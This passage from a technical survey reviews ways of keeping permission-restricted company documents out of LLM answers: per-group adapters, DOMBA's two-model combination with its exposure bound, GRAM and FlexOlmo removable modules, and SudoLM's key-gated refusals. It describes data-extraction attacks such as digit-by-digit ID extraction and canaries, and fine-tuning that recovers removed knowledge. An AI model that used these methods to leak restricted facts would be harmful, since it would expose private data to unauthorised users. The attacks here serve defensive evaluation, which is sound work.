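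Choosing adapters for each question keeps their number manageable. Ten permission groups need ten adapters, compared with up to 1,023 if the company trains one for each combination of groups. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *PERMIT* that dividing a model by permission still scales poorly as roles and permission levels multiply. Whether it does depends on how the roles overlap. A new role that may read everything in some groups and nothing in the others needs only a new rule. If the role may read only half the documents in a group, the company has to split that group in two and train again.

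Storing the adapters is easier than keeping them loaded in memory. KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*, a guide to another program for running models, advises limiting all adapters together to about 1% of the memory the model uses. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, which leaves 140 megabytes for adapters. At 10 to 50 megabytes each, as in the IBM tutorial, between two and fourteen would fit. Adapters of rank 64 on every linear layer of Llama-2-7B would have about 2.4% as many weights as the base model, or 320 megabytes, although Fleshman and colleagues say theirs have less than 0.1%. A company with hundreds of groups would therefore have to load most adapters on demand and accept slower answers.

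Deletion is a reason to divide documents more finely than permissions require. Suppose a company deletes 100 documents a week, chosen at random from a million. With 21 equal parts, nearly every part would lose a document, so the company would retrain on almost all the data each week. With 1,000 equal parts, about 95 would lose a document, and the company would retrain on less than a tenth of the data.

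Smaller parts also gave better perplexity in AdapterSwap's tests, for about the same total training time. Fleshman and colleagues suggest this is because each adapter had more weights per training token. But their parts were different websites, and the two smallest held scientific articles, so the subject may explain some of the difference. Memorisation also improves perplexity on training pages. When Jayaraman and colleagues split one question dataset into ten small groups, the separate adapters did worse on new questions than a single shared adapter.

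At the extreme, the company could train one adapter per document. It could then respect any ACL exactly, and deleting a document would mean deleting one file. But the pages in AdapterSwap's tests averaged about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 5 kilobytes, so even a 10-megabyte adapter would be 2,000 times the size of its document. A million of them would take 10 terabytes. None would learn a house style or anything else that is spread across several documents. The system would work like filtered retrieval, but with a less reliable copy of each document.

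One adapter per permission group is a better starting point, but many groups will be too small to justify one. D4 is a single document, and an adapter trained on it would give Alice little that retrieving the text wouldn't. The company could train adapters only for groups with enough documents to teach the model something general, split the largest of these groups so that deleting a document requires less retraining, and use filtered retrieval for the rest.

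## Combining two models so that neither reveals its secrets: DOMBA

An adapter trained on one small permission group's documents learns little about how the company writes, and most of what it could learn from other groups' documents isn't secret. Emails about a confidential merger, for example, also show how the company's lawyers open letters and refer to its products. Segal and colleagues designed DOMBA (short for "double model balancing") to let every user benefit from this general knowledge while keeping names, figures and plans from people who aren't allowed to read them. DOMBA runs two models side by side, each trained on different restricted documents, and makes a word unlikely unless both models give it a reasonable probability.

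### Two submodels and a copy for each group

Suppose a company has four permission groups, for payroll, legal, sales and engineering, each with hundreds of documents and its own staff.

1. The company puts payroll and legal in one partition, and sales and engineering in another.
2. It trains submodel 1 on the payroll and legal files, and submodel 2 on the sales and engineering files.
3. For each group, it copies the submodel that has not yet learned from the group's files and trains the copy on them. Payroll gets a copy of submodel 2, for example, and sales gets a copy of submodel 1.
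4. When a payroll employee asks a question, the software loads submodel 1 and the payroll copy of submodel 2, and combines their probabilities for each next token.

Both of the payroll employee's models have learned the salary bands, so the combination can state them. A salesperson gets submodel 2 and the sales copy of submodel 1. Only the sales copy has learned the salary bands, so this combination should withhold them. It keeps what the two models have in common, including the company's writing style.

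With ten groups, the company trains two submodels and ten copies, all of which can be LoRA adapters. As with separate adapters, ordinary software chooses each user's pair of models. But one of the salesperson's models contains payroll secrets, so the protection depends on how the software combines the two models' probabilities. DOMBA gives up strict non-interference to share general learning, so a change to a payroll document could slightly change the salesperson's answers.

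### Recognising a secret from two sets of probabilities

The software has no list of secrets, so it infers them by comparing the models. Segal and colleagues treat a token as secret to the extent that one model gives it a much higher probability than the other does. They illustrate this with two models and a vocabulary of four tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The office that will close is in", and the four tokens are Leeds, York, Bristol and Hull. Model 1 gives Leeds the highest probability because the company's documents mention it most often. Model 2 was trained on the closure plan.

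| Token | Model 1 | Model 2 | Relative probability, model 1 | Relative probability, model 2 | Smaller of the two | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.70 | 0.97 | 4.30 | 30.9 | 4.30 | 0.818 |
| York, Bristol, Hull (each) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.061 |

Dividing model 1's probabilities by model 2's gives 0.72 for Leeds and 10 each for York, Bristol and Hull. The three high ratios wrongly suggest that model 1 has secret information about those cities. They are high only because model 2 puts nearly all its probability on Leeds, which leaves little for the other three.

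To correct for this, Segal and colleagues calculate each model's typical probability, which is the geometric mean of its probabilities for all *n* tokens in the vocabulary:

tp = (p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ))^(1/n)

It is 0.1627 for model 1 and 0.0314 for model 2. The first divided by the second is the typical probability ratio, 5.18. A token's relative probability is its probability divided by the model's typical probability:

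r(t) = p(t) / tp

Model 2's exposure of a token t relative to model 1 is then r₂(t)/r₁(t), which is about 7.2 for Leeds and 0.52 for each of the other cities. The ratio now identifies Leeds as the secret and model 2 as the model that learned it.

### Keeping the smaller value

DOMBA combines the two relative probabilities for each token with what Segal and colleagues call a min-bounded average. This is a function *f* whose value lies between its two inputs and never exceeds a fixed multiple of the smaller one:

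f(x, y) ≤ λ · min(x, y)

The minimum qualifies with λ = 1 and the harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y), qualifies with λ = 2, but the ordinary average doesn't qualify. If one submodel gives a token a relative probability of 1 and the other gives it 1,000, the minimum is 1, the harmonic mean is just under 2 and the ordinary average is 500.5.

In the example, the software keeps 4.30 for Leeds and 0.32 for each of the others, then rescales these values to add up to 1, which gives Leeds a probability of 0.818. Its exposure over model 1 falls from 7.2 to 1.64.

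This works well only if the software uses relative probabilities. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) had earlier proposed taking the minimum of two models' raw probabilities to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text. In this example, that would give Leeds a probability of 0.96 and an exposure of 5.6, because model 2's low values for the other cities would stay almost unchanged.

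### The bound and why it holds

Segal and colleagues prove that no token's exposure by the combined model, over either submodel, can exceed:

γ = λ · √MAE

The mean absolute exposure (MAE) measures how far apart the submodels are. It is the geometric mean, over all tokens in the vocabulary, of the larger of r₁/r₂ and r₂/r₁. In the example these values are 7.18, 1.93, 1.93 and 1.93, so MAE is 2.68. With the minimum, γ is √2.68 = 1.64, which equals Leeds's exposure.

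The proof relies on any model's relative probabilities having a geometric mean of 1. When the software keeps the smaller value for each token, the geometric mean falls below 1, here to 0.61. The combined model's relative probabilities must have a geometric mean of 1 again, so they are the kept values multiplied by 1/0.61, or 1.64. No token's relative probability can exceed the smaller of its two original values by more than this factor.

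No other method of combining the two models can guarantee a lower maximum. Under any method, the combined model's relative probabilities must have a geometric mean of 1, while the smaller values from the two original models have a geometric mean of 0.61. At least one token's relative probability must therefore be at least 1.64 times the smaller value for that token.

The bound is tighter when the submodels' relative probabilities differ for only a few tokens. In a vocabulary of 40,478 tokens, if one submodel weighted a single token 1,000 times as heavily as the other did, and the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens were the same in both, γ would be about 1.0002. Real training shifts the probabilities of most tokens a little, which makes γ larger.

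A token's actual probability can rise by more than 64% under a bound of 1.64, because the typical probability changes too. York has a probability of 0.01 in model 2 and 0.061 in the combination, a sixfold increase. The bound applies to each token separately, so if every token in a ten-token phrase reached an exposure of 1.64, the exposures would multiply to about 140.

### Films and recipes

No public dataset comes with real access lists, so Segal and colleagues used 10,829 recipes for ten kinds of dish, such as pizza, and 22,742 reviews of 50 films. They treated each dish or film as a permission group. The stand-ins for secrets were cast members' names in the reviews and, in the recipes, ingredients at least ten times more common in one dish than overall. They held back a tenth of each group for testing.

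Their base model was OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018, which has 117 million weights. They chose it because newer models would already contain information about many of the films. They trained LoRA adapters for it and compared DOMBA with several alternatives, including SUBMIX, an earlier method by Ginart and colleagues that combines models under a form of differential privacy. The table gives results after two passes over the data, with recipes before the slash and films after it.

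| Method | Perplexity, user's own group | Perplexity, new groups | Secret inference | Canary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 / 41.6 | 19.9 / 48.4 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 14.5 / 28.0 |
| Ordinary average of two submodels | 17.8 / 43.6 | 22.3 / 49.4 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 14.8 / 23.9 |
| SUBMIX | 25.4 / 48.5 | 29.6 / 50.8 | 0.76 / 0.80 | 4.7 / 4.0 |
| DOMBA without the copies for each group | 21.1 / 49.8 | 24.5 / 51.9 | 0.60 / 0.64 | 3.2 / 2.2 |
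| DOMBA | 16.9 / 42.5 | 25.2 / 52.2 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 2.9 / 2.4 |
| Separate model for each group | 27.9 / 54.2 | 45.2 / 63.4 | not reported | not reported |

On unseen text from the user's own group, DOMBA closed 90% of the gap between separate models and the unprotected model for recipes, and 93% for films. This is the main evidence that it shares general learning across groups. However, the separate models may have performed worse than they could have, because the dish with the fewest recipes had under 370 for training, and two passes over so little text allow few weight updates.

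Much of DOMBA's success comes from the copies for each group. Without them, perplexity on recipes from the user's own group rose from 16.9 to 21.1.

For new groups, the dishes and films that no model had trained on, DOMBA's perplexity was 27% higher than the unprotected model's on recipes and 8% higher on films. The unprotected model had not learned these groups' secrets, so they cannot explain its advantage. The gap probably arises because the minimum suppresses harmless knowledge that only one submodel has learned, along with the secrets.

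DOMBA had a far lower worst-case exposure than the other combinations. Across all the runs, the highest exposure of any token in the data was 4.69 for DOMBA, compared with 85,000 for SUBMIX and 13 billion for the ordinary average. But the theorem nearly guarantees that DOMBA will do best on this measure, so the attacks are a better test.

The secret inference attack is a membership test on single phrases. It uses a reference model to distinguish a real secret from a substitute of the same kind, such as another actor's name. Against DOMBA, the attack's area under the curve was 0.54 on recipes, close to guessing, but 0.62 on films. Some of the 0.62 may not be leakage, because a review often gives clues to a name. The separate models' scores would have served as a control, but Segal and colleagues didn't report them.

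The canary test avoids this problem by using random words. Segal and colleagues inserted a phrase of seven random words into each group's training data 30 times, then measured how the model ranked it among all phrases of the same length. A score of *s* means that a fraction 2^(−s) of those phrases were more probable than the canary. For the model trained on everything, about one phrase in 23,000 was more probable on recipes, and one in 270 million on films. For DOMBA, the figures were about one in seven and one in five. A phrase the model had never learned would typically score 1, with half of all phrases more probable. DOMBA's scores are therefore low but still above that of an unlearned phrase. They are also medians, so as many as half of the groups could have scored higher.

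### A harder test on larger models

The same team, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, tested the method on much larger models and against stronger attacks in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026). They trained pairs of submodels with 7 billion weights each, usually for 50 passes over 3,000 examples to make the submodels memorise as much as possible. They left out the copies for each group, so every attacker had the access of a user with no rights to the documents.

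One dataset paired invented names with ten-digit ID numbers. The attacker supplied a name and asked for the ID one digit at a time. The table also gives average canary scores from another dataset, where each canary had three random words and appeared three times.

| Method | Average digits extracted | Complete IDs | Canary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unprotected submodel | 7.4 | 73% | 28 |
| Minimum of raw probabilities | 2.4 | 15% | 8.8 |
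| DOMBA's combination | 1.9 | 6% | 3.6 |
| DOMBA's combination with smoothing | 0.43 | under 0.1% | 1.4 |
| Unprotected submodel, on examples it never trained on | 0.12 | almost none | 1.4 |

DOMBA's combination still revealed about one ID in 17, although only one submodel had learned each ID. An example from the 2026 paper helps explain how. One model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01. The other model has not learned the ID and gives every digit 0.10. Taking the minimum of relative probabilities gives the correct digit about 0.15 and each wrong digit about 0.09.

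Taking the minimum has kept the correct digit's probability from rising much, but it has also preserved part of the first model's reduction in the wrong digits' probabilities. The correct digit is therefore the most probable one, even though the exposure is only 1.5. That small lead is enough to reveal the digit if the software always outputs the most probable token or the attacker can ask the same question many times. In practice, the other submodel's probabilities are rarely so even, and the differences among them probably hide the correct digit most of the time.

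Smoothing repairs this. Before combining the submodels, the software keeps each one's relative probabilities for only ten tokens, those that do most to set it apart from the base model. It measures a token's contribution as:

p(t) · log(r(t) / r_base(t))

For every other token, it uses the base model's relative probability, slightly rescaled. In a full-sized vocabulary, the wrong digits have negative contributions because training lowered their probabilities, so they return to their base values. The minimum then limits the correct digit to roughly its base value too, and the ten digits end up with nearly equal probabilities.

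Smoothing hardly affected general usefulness. On new text, the smoothed combination predicted the next token correctly 50% of the time for mathematical abstracts, 39% for stories and 72% for code, compared with 50%, 40% and 69% without smoothing. However, smoothing requires running a third model, the base model.

Segal and colleagues also repeated the ID attack with LoRA adapters, which is how a company would probably use DOMBA. On average, a single unprotected adapter revealed 9.8 of the ten digits, while DOMBA's combination revealed 0.9 and the smoothed version 0.39. They didn't test whether smoothing preserves restricted facts for users authorised to know them. It probably would, since both of an authorised user's models rank the correct token highly and would keep it among their ten.

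### When both partitions contain the same secret

Suppose the legal files discuss the closure of the Leeds office, and a sales memo tells staff to move their Leeds customers. Both submodels learn about the closure. The minimum of two high values is high, so an engineer who isn't allowed to read either document could still get the secret from the combined model. The bound holds, but it offers no protection because both submodels expose the secret.

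Segal and colleagues therefore say that groups with shared secrets must go in the same partition. But their training procedure assigns groups to partitions at random, which separates a given pair half the time. If a company had five separate pairs of groups with shared secrets, random assignment would have only a 1 in 32 chance of keeping every pair together.

To assign the groups deliberately, the company can draw a point for each group and link any two that share a secret. A safe division exists only if the points form at least two unconnected clusters, and it is useful only if no cluster contains nearly everything. Segal and colleagues expect most organisations to meet this condition because their documents cover diverse topics, but they haven't tested this, and the films and recipes they used could not test it. In many companies, the finance department sees every project's budget, so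 it would connect all the other groups. Such a company could leave finance's files out of the shared submodels and train both models on them only for finance staff, but everyone else would then lose any general knowledge the models could have learned from those files.

More submodels would also help. Vyas and colleagues show that if protected material appears in up to *m* documents, dividing the data into *m* + 1 parts leaves at least one model that never trains on it. By the same logic, protecting a secret shared by three permission groups takes four submodels. Each would learn from about a quarter of the data, and the software would have to run all four for every answer. Segal and colleagues mention using more partitions as future work.

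A related experiment suggests that a small overlap between the two models' training data may do limited damage. In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) trained two models on stories from Reddit and deliberately put some of the same stories in both training sets. In the 5% of outputs that copied most, the longest copied passage averaged 26 characters with no overlap, 30 with 10% overlap, 48 with 33% and 748 with 66%.

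Segal and colleagues cite this result as evidence that such methods can tolerate overlap, but it is less reassuring for permissions than for copyright. "The Leeds office will close in March" has only 36 characters, so a method could do well on this measure and still reveal the main point of D4. Unlike DOMBA, which treats each token separately, Abad and colleagues' method tracks which model has dominated the text so far and gives that model less weight.

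### Users with several rights

Segal and colleagues tested only users who belong to one permission group. For users in several groups, they suggest mixing the outputs of several models, as Tiwari and colleagues do, but they do not explore this. A manager allowed to read both payroll and sales files would then use two pairs of models, and neither pair could properly combine facts from both groups.

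The company could instead extend the third training step. The manager needs a copy of submodel 1 further trained on the sales files and a copy of submodel 2 further trained on the payroll files. Both copies have then been trained on payroll and sales, but only one has been trained on legal and only the other on engineering. The copy of submodel 1 that any user needs depends only on the user's rights in the second partition, and the copy of submodel 2 depends only on rights in the first. With ten groups split evenly, 32 versions of each submodel would cover every combination of rights, for a total of 64 adapters, compared with the 1,023 that Union could need. This extension is untested, and further training on several groups might make a copy lose some of what it learned from its own partition.

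Deletion requires more retraining than with separate adapters. If a company with ten groups, five in each partition, deletes one payroll document, it has to retrain submodel 1, the five copies made from it and the payroll copy of submodel 2. That is seven of its twelve adapters, whereas a system with one adapter per group would retrain one.

Running two models need not slow down answers much. Abad and colleagues generated 15.8 tokens a second with two 7-billion-weight models on one graphics processor, and 16.3 with a single model. Segal and colleagues suggest training a single model to imitate the combination if two models take up too much memory. The company would need one such model for each set of permissions, and each would leak whatever the combination still leaks.

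## Separating knowledge during pretraining: GRAM

DOMBA separates secrets from general knowledge after training, when it combines two models' predictions. A developer can instead choose which weights learn from which text during pretraining. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) does this with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). A GRAM model has a large core that every user shares and a small removable module for each restricted subject.

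Researchers at AE Studio developed GRAM with Anthropic to limit who can use dangerous knowledge. For example, a vetted laboratory might get a model with advanced virology knowledge, while other customers get the same model without it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary, and none of the company's production models use GRAM.

### A shared core and removable modules

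Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, a group of neurons that seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a smaller block beside it for each restricted subject. For an input x, the layer's output is:

y = Σ mᵢEᵢ(x), summed over i = 1 to N

E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each mᵢ is a switch set to 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. If the example company had one module for pay and one for closures, Bob's questions would use only the core, Charlie's would use the core and the pay module, and Alice's would use the core and both modules. Ordinary software would set the switches, as it does with adapters.

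Switching off the pay module protects salaries only if training has put them there and nowhere else. For each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, which is the change to every weight that would make the text more probable. Cloud and colleagues introduced the idea of choosing which weights receive that change, depending on the data, in *Gradient Routing* (2024). GRAM makes the choice from a label that gives the text's subject:

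| Training text | Blocks switched on | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core and, with probability p_cr, one random module | Everything switched on |
| Restricted subject *i* | The core and module *i* | Module *i* always, the core with probability p_as |

For these updates, the core includes all the model's other shared weights as well as the feed-forward blocks.

The probability p_as, called auxiliary spread, controls how much the core learns from restricted text. At 0, the core learns nothing directly from that text. At higher values, it can learn useful general patterns, such as how scientific papers are written, but it also learns some of the restricted knowledge.

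The probability p_cr, called core robustness, prepares the model to run with different combinations of modules switched on. If modules were never on during training on general text, switching one on later would make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

Both probabilities weaken the separation. In their main test, Roland and colleagues set p_as to 0.5, so about half of the restricted batches changed weights that every user shares. Core robustness also lets restricted text influence the core indirectly, because the core adjusts to modules that have learned from that text. GRAM therefore lacks non-interference, meaning that changing a document Bob may not read could change the answers he gets. Researchers have to measure how well GRAM separates knowledge, because its design doesn't guarantee separation.

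### Compute ratio and elicited forgetting

Roland and colleagues measure performance by compute ratio, which converts a model's loss into an amount of training. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls during training. They then find the point at which the baseline had the same loss as the model under test.

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology is 2.2 at step 6,000 and 2.0 at the end. If a GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 2.2, its compute ratio on virology is 6,000/10,000 = 0.6. If its loss is 2.0, the ratio is 1. The ratio can exceed 1 because Roland and colleagues fit a curve to the baseline's losses and extend it beyond the end of training.

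Much of any virology paper is ordinary English and basic science, which a model can predict without having read about viruses. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model has kept 60% of its virology knowledge. The score has to be compared with that of a filtered model, which is trained from scratch without the restricted text.

A low score could also mean that the knowledge is still in the core but hard to reach. Roland and colleagues test for this by fine-tuning the model on a small sample of the removed subject and computing the ratio again. They call this new ratio elicited forget performance. If the knowledge was only hard to reach, a little training should bring most of it back. Bob can't fine-tune the company's model from a chat window, but the test still helps show what his version contains.

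### Switching off aliens and deadlines

The first experiment used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four restricted topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, their own modules in a model with 26 million weights. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one on the other 44 topics alone and four on those 44 plus one restricted topic each.

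| Method | General topics | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

One GRAM model came within about 0.02 of the five filtered models on every measure. MaxEnt trains a finished model to make uncertain predictions on unwanted text. The model's score on removed topics rose from 0.84 to 0.98 after fine-tuning, so MaxEnt had mostly hidden the knowledge.

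Roland and colleagues also gave the model the opening of a story in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home. With the alien module on, the model wrote that Samuel found a small alien with big round eyes. With it off, the model still continued the story, but Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields instead.

The shared core matters a lot when the restricted groups are small. An earlier design called DEMix gives each subject a module of equal size and has no large core that is always on. It scored only 0.25 on general topics and 0.18 on retained ones. Roland and colleagues attribute this to each module having to learn basic language from its own share of the data.

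Roland and colleagues also measured how much stricter separation hurts performance. Setting p_as to 0 rather than 1 lowered the ratio from 1.04 to 0.88 on retained topics and from 0.89 to 0.69 on removed ones. When they instead set p_cr to 0, the general score was 0.98 with every module off but only 0.87 with one on. A company that wanted the core to learn nothing from restricted documents would need to set both probabilities to 0, a combination they don't report.

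### Four technical subjects and larger models

The next test used more realistic text and a model with 800 million weights. The general training data was about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Lisp stood in for a company's private code.

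GRAM again performed about as well as the filtered models, using a fifth of their total training compute. Removing a module mainly made specialist words harder to predict. In one example sentence about nuclear fission, the loss rose on words such as "fission" and "scission" and hardly changed on ordinary vocabulary. Roland and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how consistent it is.

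LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this test. Roland and colleagues added the LoRA adapters to a frozen model trained only on general text, so this version has the strict separation that GRAM lacks. If an organisation has labelled all its documents correctly, the experiment gives it little reason to prefer GRAM.

Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more data for the larger ones. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, whether they used GRAM, LoRA or filtering. They suggest that small models improve mostly by learning general language patterns, which help with every subject, while large models gain more from specialist text. Removing that text therefore hurts a large model more, relative to a baseline of the same size.

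Roland and colleagues note in a blog post that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A company deciding what Bob could learn from a model would care about this absolute level. The researchers ran each of the two largest sizes only once, and they attribute GRAM's unusually high score on retained virology at 5 billion weights to a change in their training procedure.

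Recovery by fine-tuning also became harder as model size increased, partly because every model was fine-tuned on the same sample of about half a million tokens per subject. That sample was roughly 22% of the subject's original training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with more data would recover more of the subject knowledge.

### Documents with missing labels

GRAM's advantage is clearest when some labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a 400-million-weight model. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, so the shared weights learned from any virology in it. GRAM switched on the core and every module when training on unlabelled text, and updated all of them.

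With the modules then switched off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. It also scored slightly lower on general text, 0.96 against 0.99. To get good results in this test, Roland and colleagues had to shrink the core a little and make the modules much smaller, so a company couldn't assume the settings from the other experiments would work.

The likely explanation is an effect called absorption. Once labelled virology papers have trained the virology module, that module takes up much of the learning from similar papers, even unlabelled ones. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence of absorption in an earlier method of the same kind. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, with some weights reserved for Spanish, and found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed those weights.

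They also estimated how much Spanish the other weights had learned. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, this share stayed between 0.5% and 2% in their largest model, which had 64 million weights. With filtering, the share would be 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

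This suggests a way for a company to limit the damage from misfiled documents. If someone saves a salary table in a folder open to all staff, GRAM's pay module might absorb most of what the model learns from the table, because the table resembles other pay documents.

This works only if the company leaves the table unlabelled. If the software relies on the folder's permissions without checking them, it labels the table as general text and trains the core on it. With four modules and p_cr at 0.2, the pay module would be on for only 5% of such batches. The company would therefore have to apply the general label only to documents that someone has checked.

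Shilov and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia in a similar way, with biology as the subject to remove. They treated only a tenth of the non-biology articles as definitely general text and let all the weights learn from the rest. At any level of general performance, their method removed more biology than filtering did, even when the filter also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. This is encouraging for companies because Wikipedia's subject labels contain natural errors, and articles on other subjects often include some biology.

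Company filing errors may still be harder to absorb. In the half-labelled test, the missing labels were random, so every module had plenty of correctly labelled examples to learn from. A team that always uses the wrong folder would mislabel all its documents in the same way, and Roland and colleagues leave such patterns to future work. Absorption also depends on what a document is about, which may not match who is allowed to read it. The plan to close an office might be the only document of its kind, and then no module would have learned to absorb it. The leakage figures are also averages over a whole language, so the core could still have memorised one important sentence.

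### Using several modules at once

Roland and colleagues tested how well GRAM modules and LoRA adapters combine. They measured performance on a subject, such as virology, with only that subject's component on, and again with all four on. GRAM's scores stayed about the same, while LoRA's fell on every subject. Four GRAM modules therefore give 16 usable versions of one model, and Alice could use every module she is entitled to without the averaging that weakened Jayaraman and colleagues' adapters.

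This result surprised GRAM's developers because GRAM never trains with all its labelled modules on together. They don't yet know the cause. The shape of the modules doesn't seem to explain GRAM's behaviour more generally, since its scores on retained and removed subjects changed little when they built the modules as LoRA adapters in a smaller model. The important difference may be that GRAM trains the core and modules together from the start.

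The test also doesn't show that GRAM can combine facts from several modules. Predicting a virology paper requires only the virology module, provided the others don't interfere. A harder test would include questions that each require two modules, like the database questions Alabdulkareem and colleagues used.

### From broad subjects to individual documents

A GRAM module covers a broad subject, whereas a permission group can be a handful of files on several subjects. Roland and colleagues tested up to 20 modules on the children's stories. Scores on retained topics stayed at about 0.9, but removal became slightly less effective as they divided the same amount of restricted text among more topics. A company with 500 permission groups would be far outside the tested range. At the module size used in the 800-million-weight model, 500 modules would have 24.6 billion weights, about 30 times as many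 as the model itself.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) separate knowledge much more finely in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles and treated each article as its own source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determined a fixed random set of 100 neurons from the pool, and only those and the shared neurons were active when the model trained on that article.

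The model tends to store facts found in only one article in that article's 100 neurons, because fewer other articles interfere with them there. When the researchers turned off an article's neurons, the model lost the facts unique to that article about as thoroughly as if it had been retrained without the article. It kept facts that also appeared in other articles.

A company wants this when it deletes a document, but it can be a problem for permissions. If the same salary band appears in D2 and D3, the shared neurons may learn it, and Bob could get it from the model even with both documents' sets switched off. The sets also overlap. With 100 neurons drawn from 8,000, each neuron is assigned to about 75,000 articles on average, so the set for a document Bob is allowed to read contains neurons also trained on many documents restricted from him.

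The evidence for GRAM also comes almost entirely from prediction loss. Loss is averaged over many tokens, and a salary takes up only a few of them, so a model could have a high average loss on pay documents and still give the correct salary when asked. Roland and colleagues didn't measure how often their models answered questions correctly or revealed particular facts, so their scores can't be compared directly with the extraction rates for adapters or DOMBA.

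Roland and colleagues also didn't turn a GRAM model into an assistant. Developers normally do this after pretraining through instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good answers. The researchers don't know whether instruction tuning would strengthen or weaken the separation. If the examples contained restricted facts and the training updated the core, those facts would reach every user.

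Changing permissions would be expensive too. A company can bar Charlie from the pay module immediately, but to remove every effect of D3, it has to pretrain the model again, because D3 may have changed the core. Few companies could afford to pretrain a model even once. GRAM therefore seems better suited to AI developers selling access to a few broad subjects than to companies enforcing document permissions.

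### FlexOlmo: removable parts from separate owners

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps the strict separation that GRAM gives up. It lets several organisations contribute to one model without sharing their data. Each organisation freezes a copy of the same public model and trains an additional set of feed-forward blocks, called an expert, on its own text. A small component called a router selects which experts process each token. To exclude an organisation's data, the software removes that organisation's expert and the expert's entry in the router.

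Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-weight public model with seven experts, trained on material such as news, code and academic papers. The combination averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

The router can weaken this separation slightly. Shi and colleagues offer an optional last step that tunes all the router's entries together on public texts resembling each owner's data. They choose these texts with a classifier trained on the private data, so an owner's documents can influence which of the other experts the model uses, even after that owner's expert is removed. Skipping this step keeps the separation strict and lowers the average score by only about one point, to 51.3. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that each owner's router entry also starts as the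 average vector of the owner's private documents, which reveals something about those documents to anyone who receives the entry.

People who are allowed to use an expert can also extract some of its training text. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematical documents and generated ten continuations of each. They recovered 0.7% of the documents almost word for word from the combined model, compared with 0.1% from the public model, which had never trained on them. They recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive data. This extraction would be harmless inside a company that applied the all-documents rule to each expert.

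FlexOlmo's experts have more than 4 billion weights each, which makes them too large to use for hundreds of permission groups. They would suit a few big divisions or partner organisations better. Turning the combined model into an assistant may also compromise the separation. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that freezing the shared layers works in pretraining but not in the later training that teaches skills such as using tools. Its method lets each owner change the shared layers and then averages the resulting versions. To exclude an owner completely, the company would have to recompute that average without the owner's version for every combination of experts that its users may have.

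## Training one model to check the user's permissions: SudoLM and Chain-of-Authorization

Adapters, modules and experts keep restricted knowledge in weights that software can leave out when a user lacks permission. Learned authorisation instead sends every question through the same weights and trains the model to refuse unauthorised ones. Jayaraman and colleagues' labels made almost no difference, but their training data contained no refusals. Other researchers included refusals and got much stronger results.

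### A secret key in the prompt

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's knowledge into public and privileged parts, and trains the model to share privileged knowledge only if the prompt contains a secret "SUDO key", a string of ten random tokens. The key goes in the system prompt, the opening part of the prompt, which the operator's software usually writes, so a company could insert the key whenever Alice logs in without showing it to her. In one example where the key appeared in the user's question instead, the model treated it as a mix of languages and tried to translate it.

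Each training example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one:

| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Public question | Helpful answer | Refusal |
| Restricted question with the key | Helpful answer | Refusal |
| Restricted question without the key | Refusal | Helpful answer |

Liu and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is:

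L = −log σ( β · log[f(y⁺|x) / f₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[f(y⁻|x) / f₀(y⁻|x)] )

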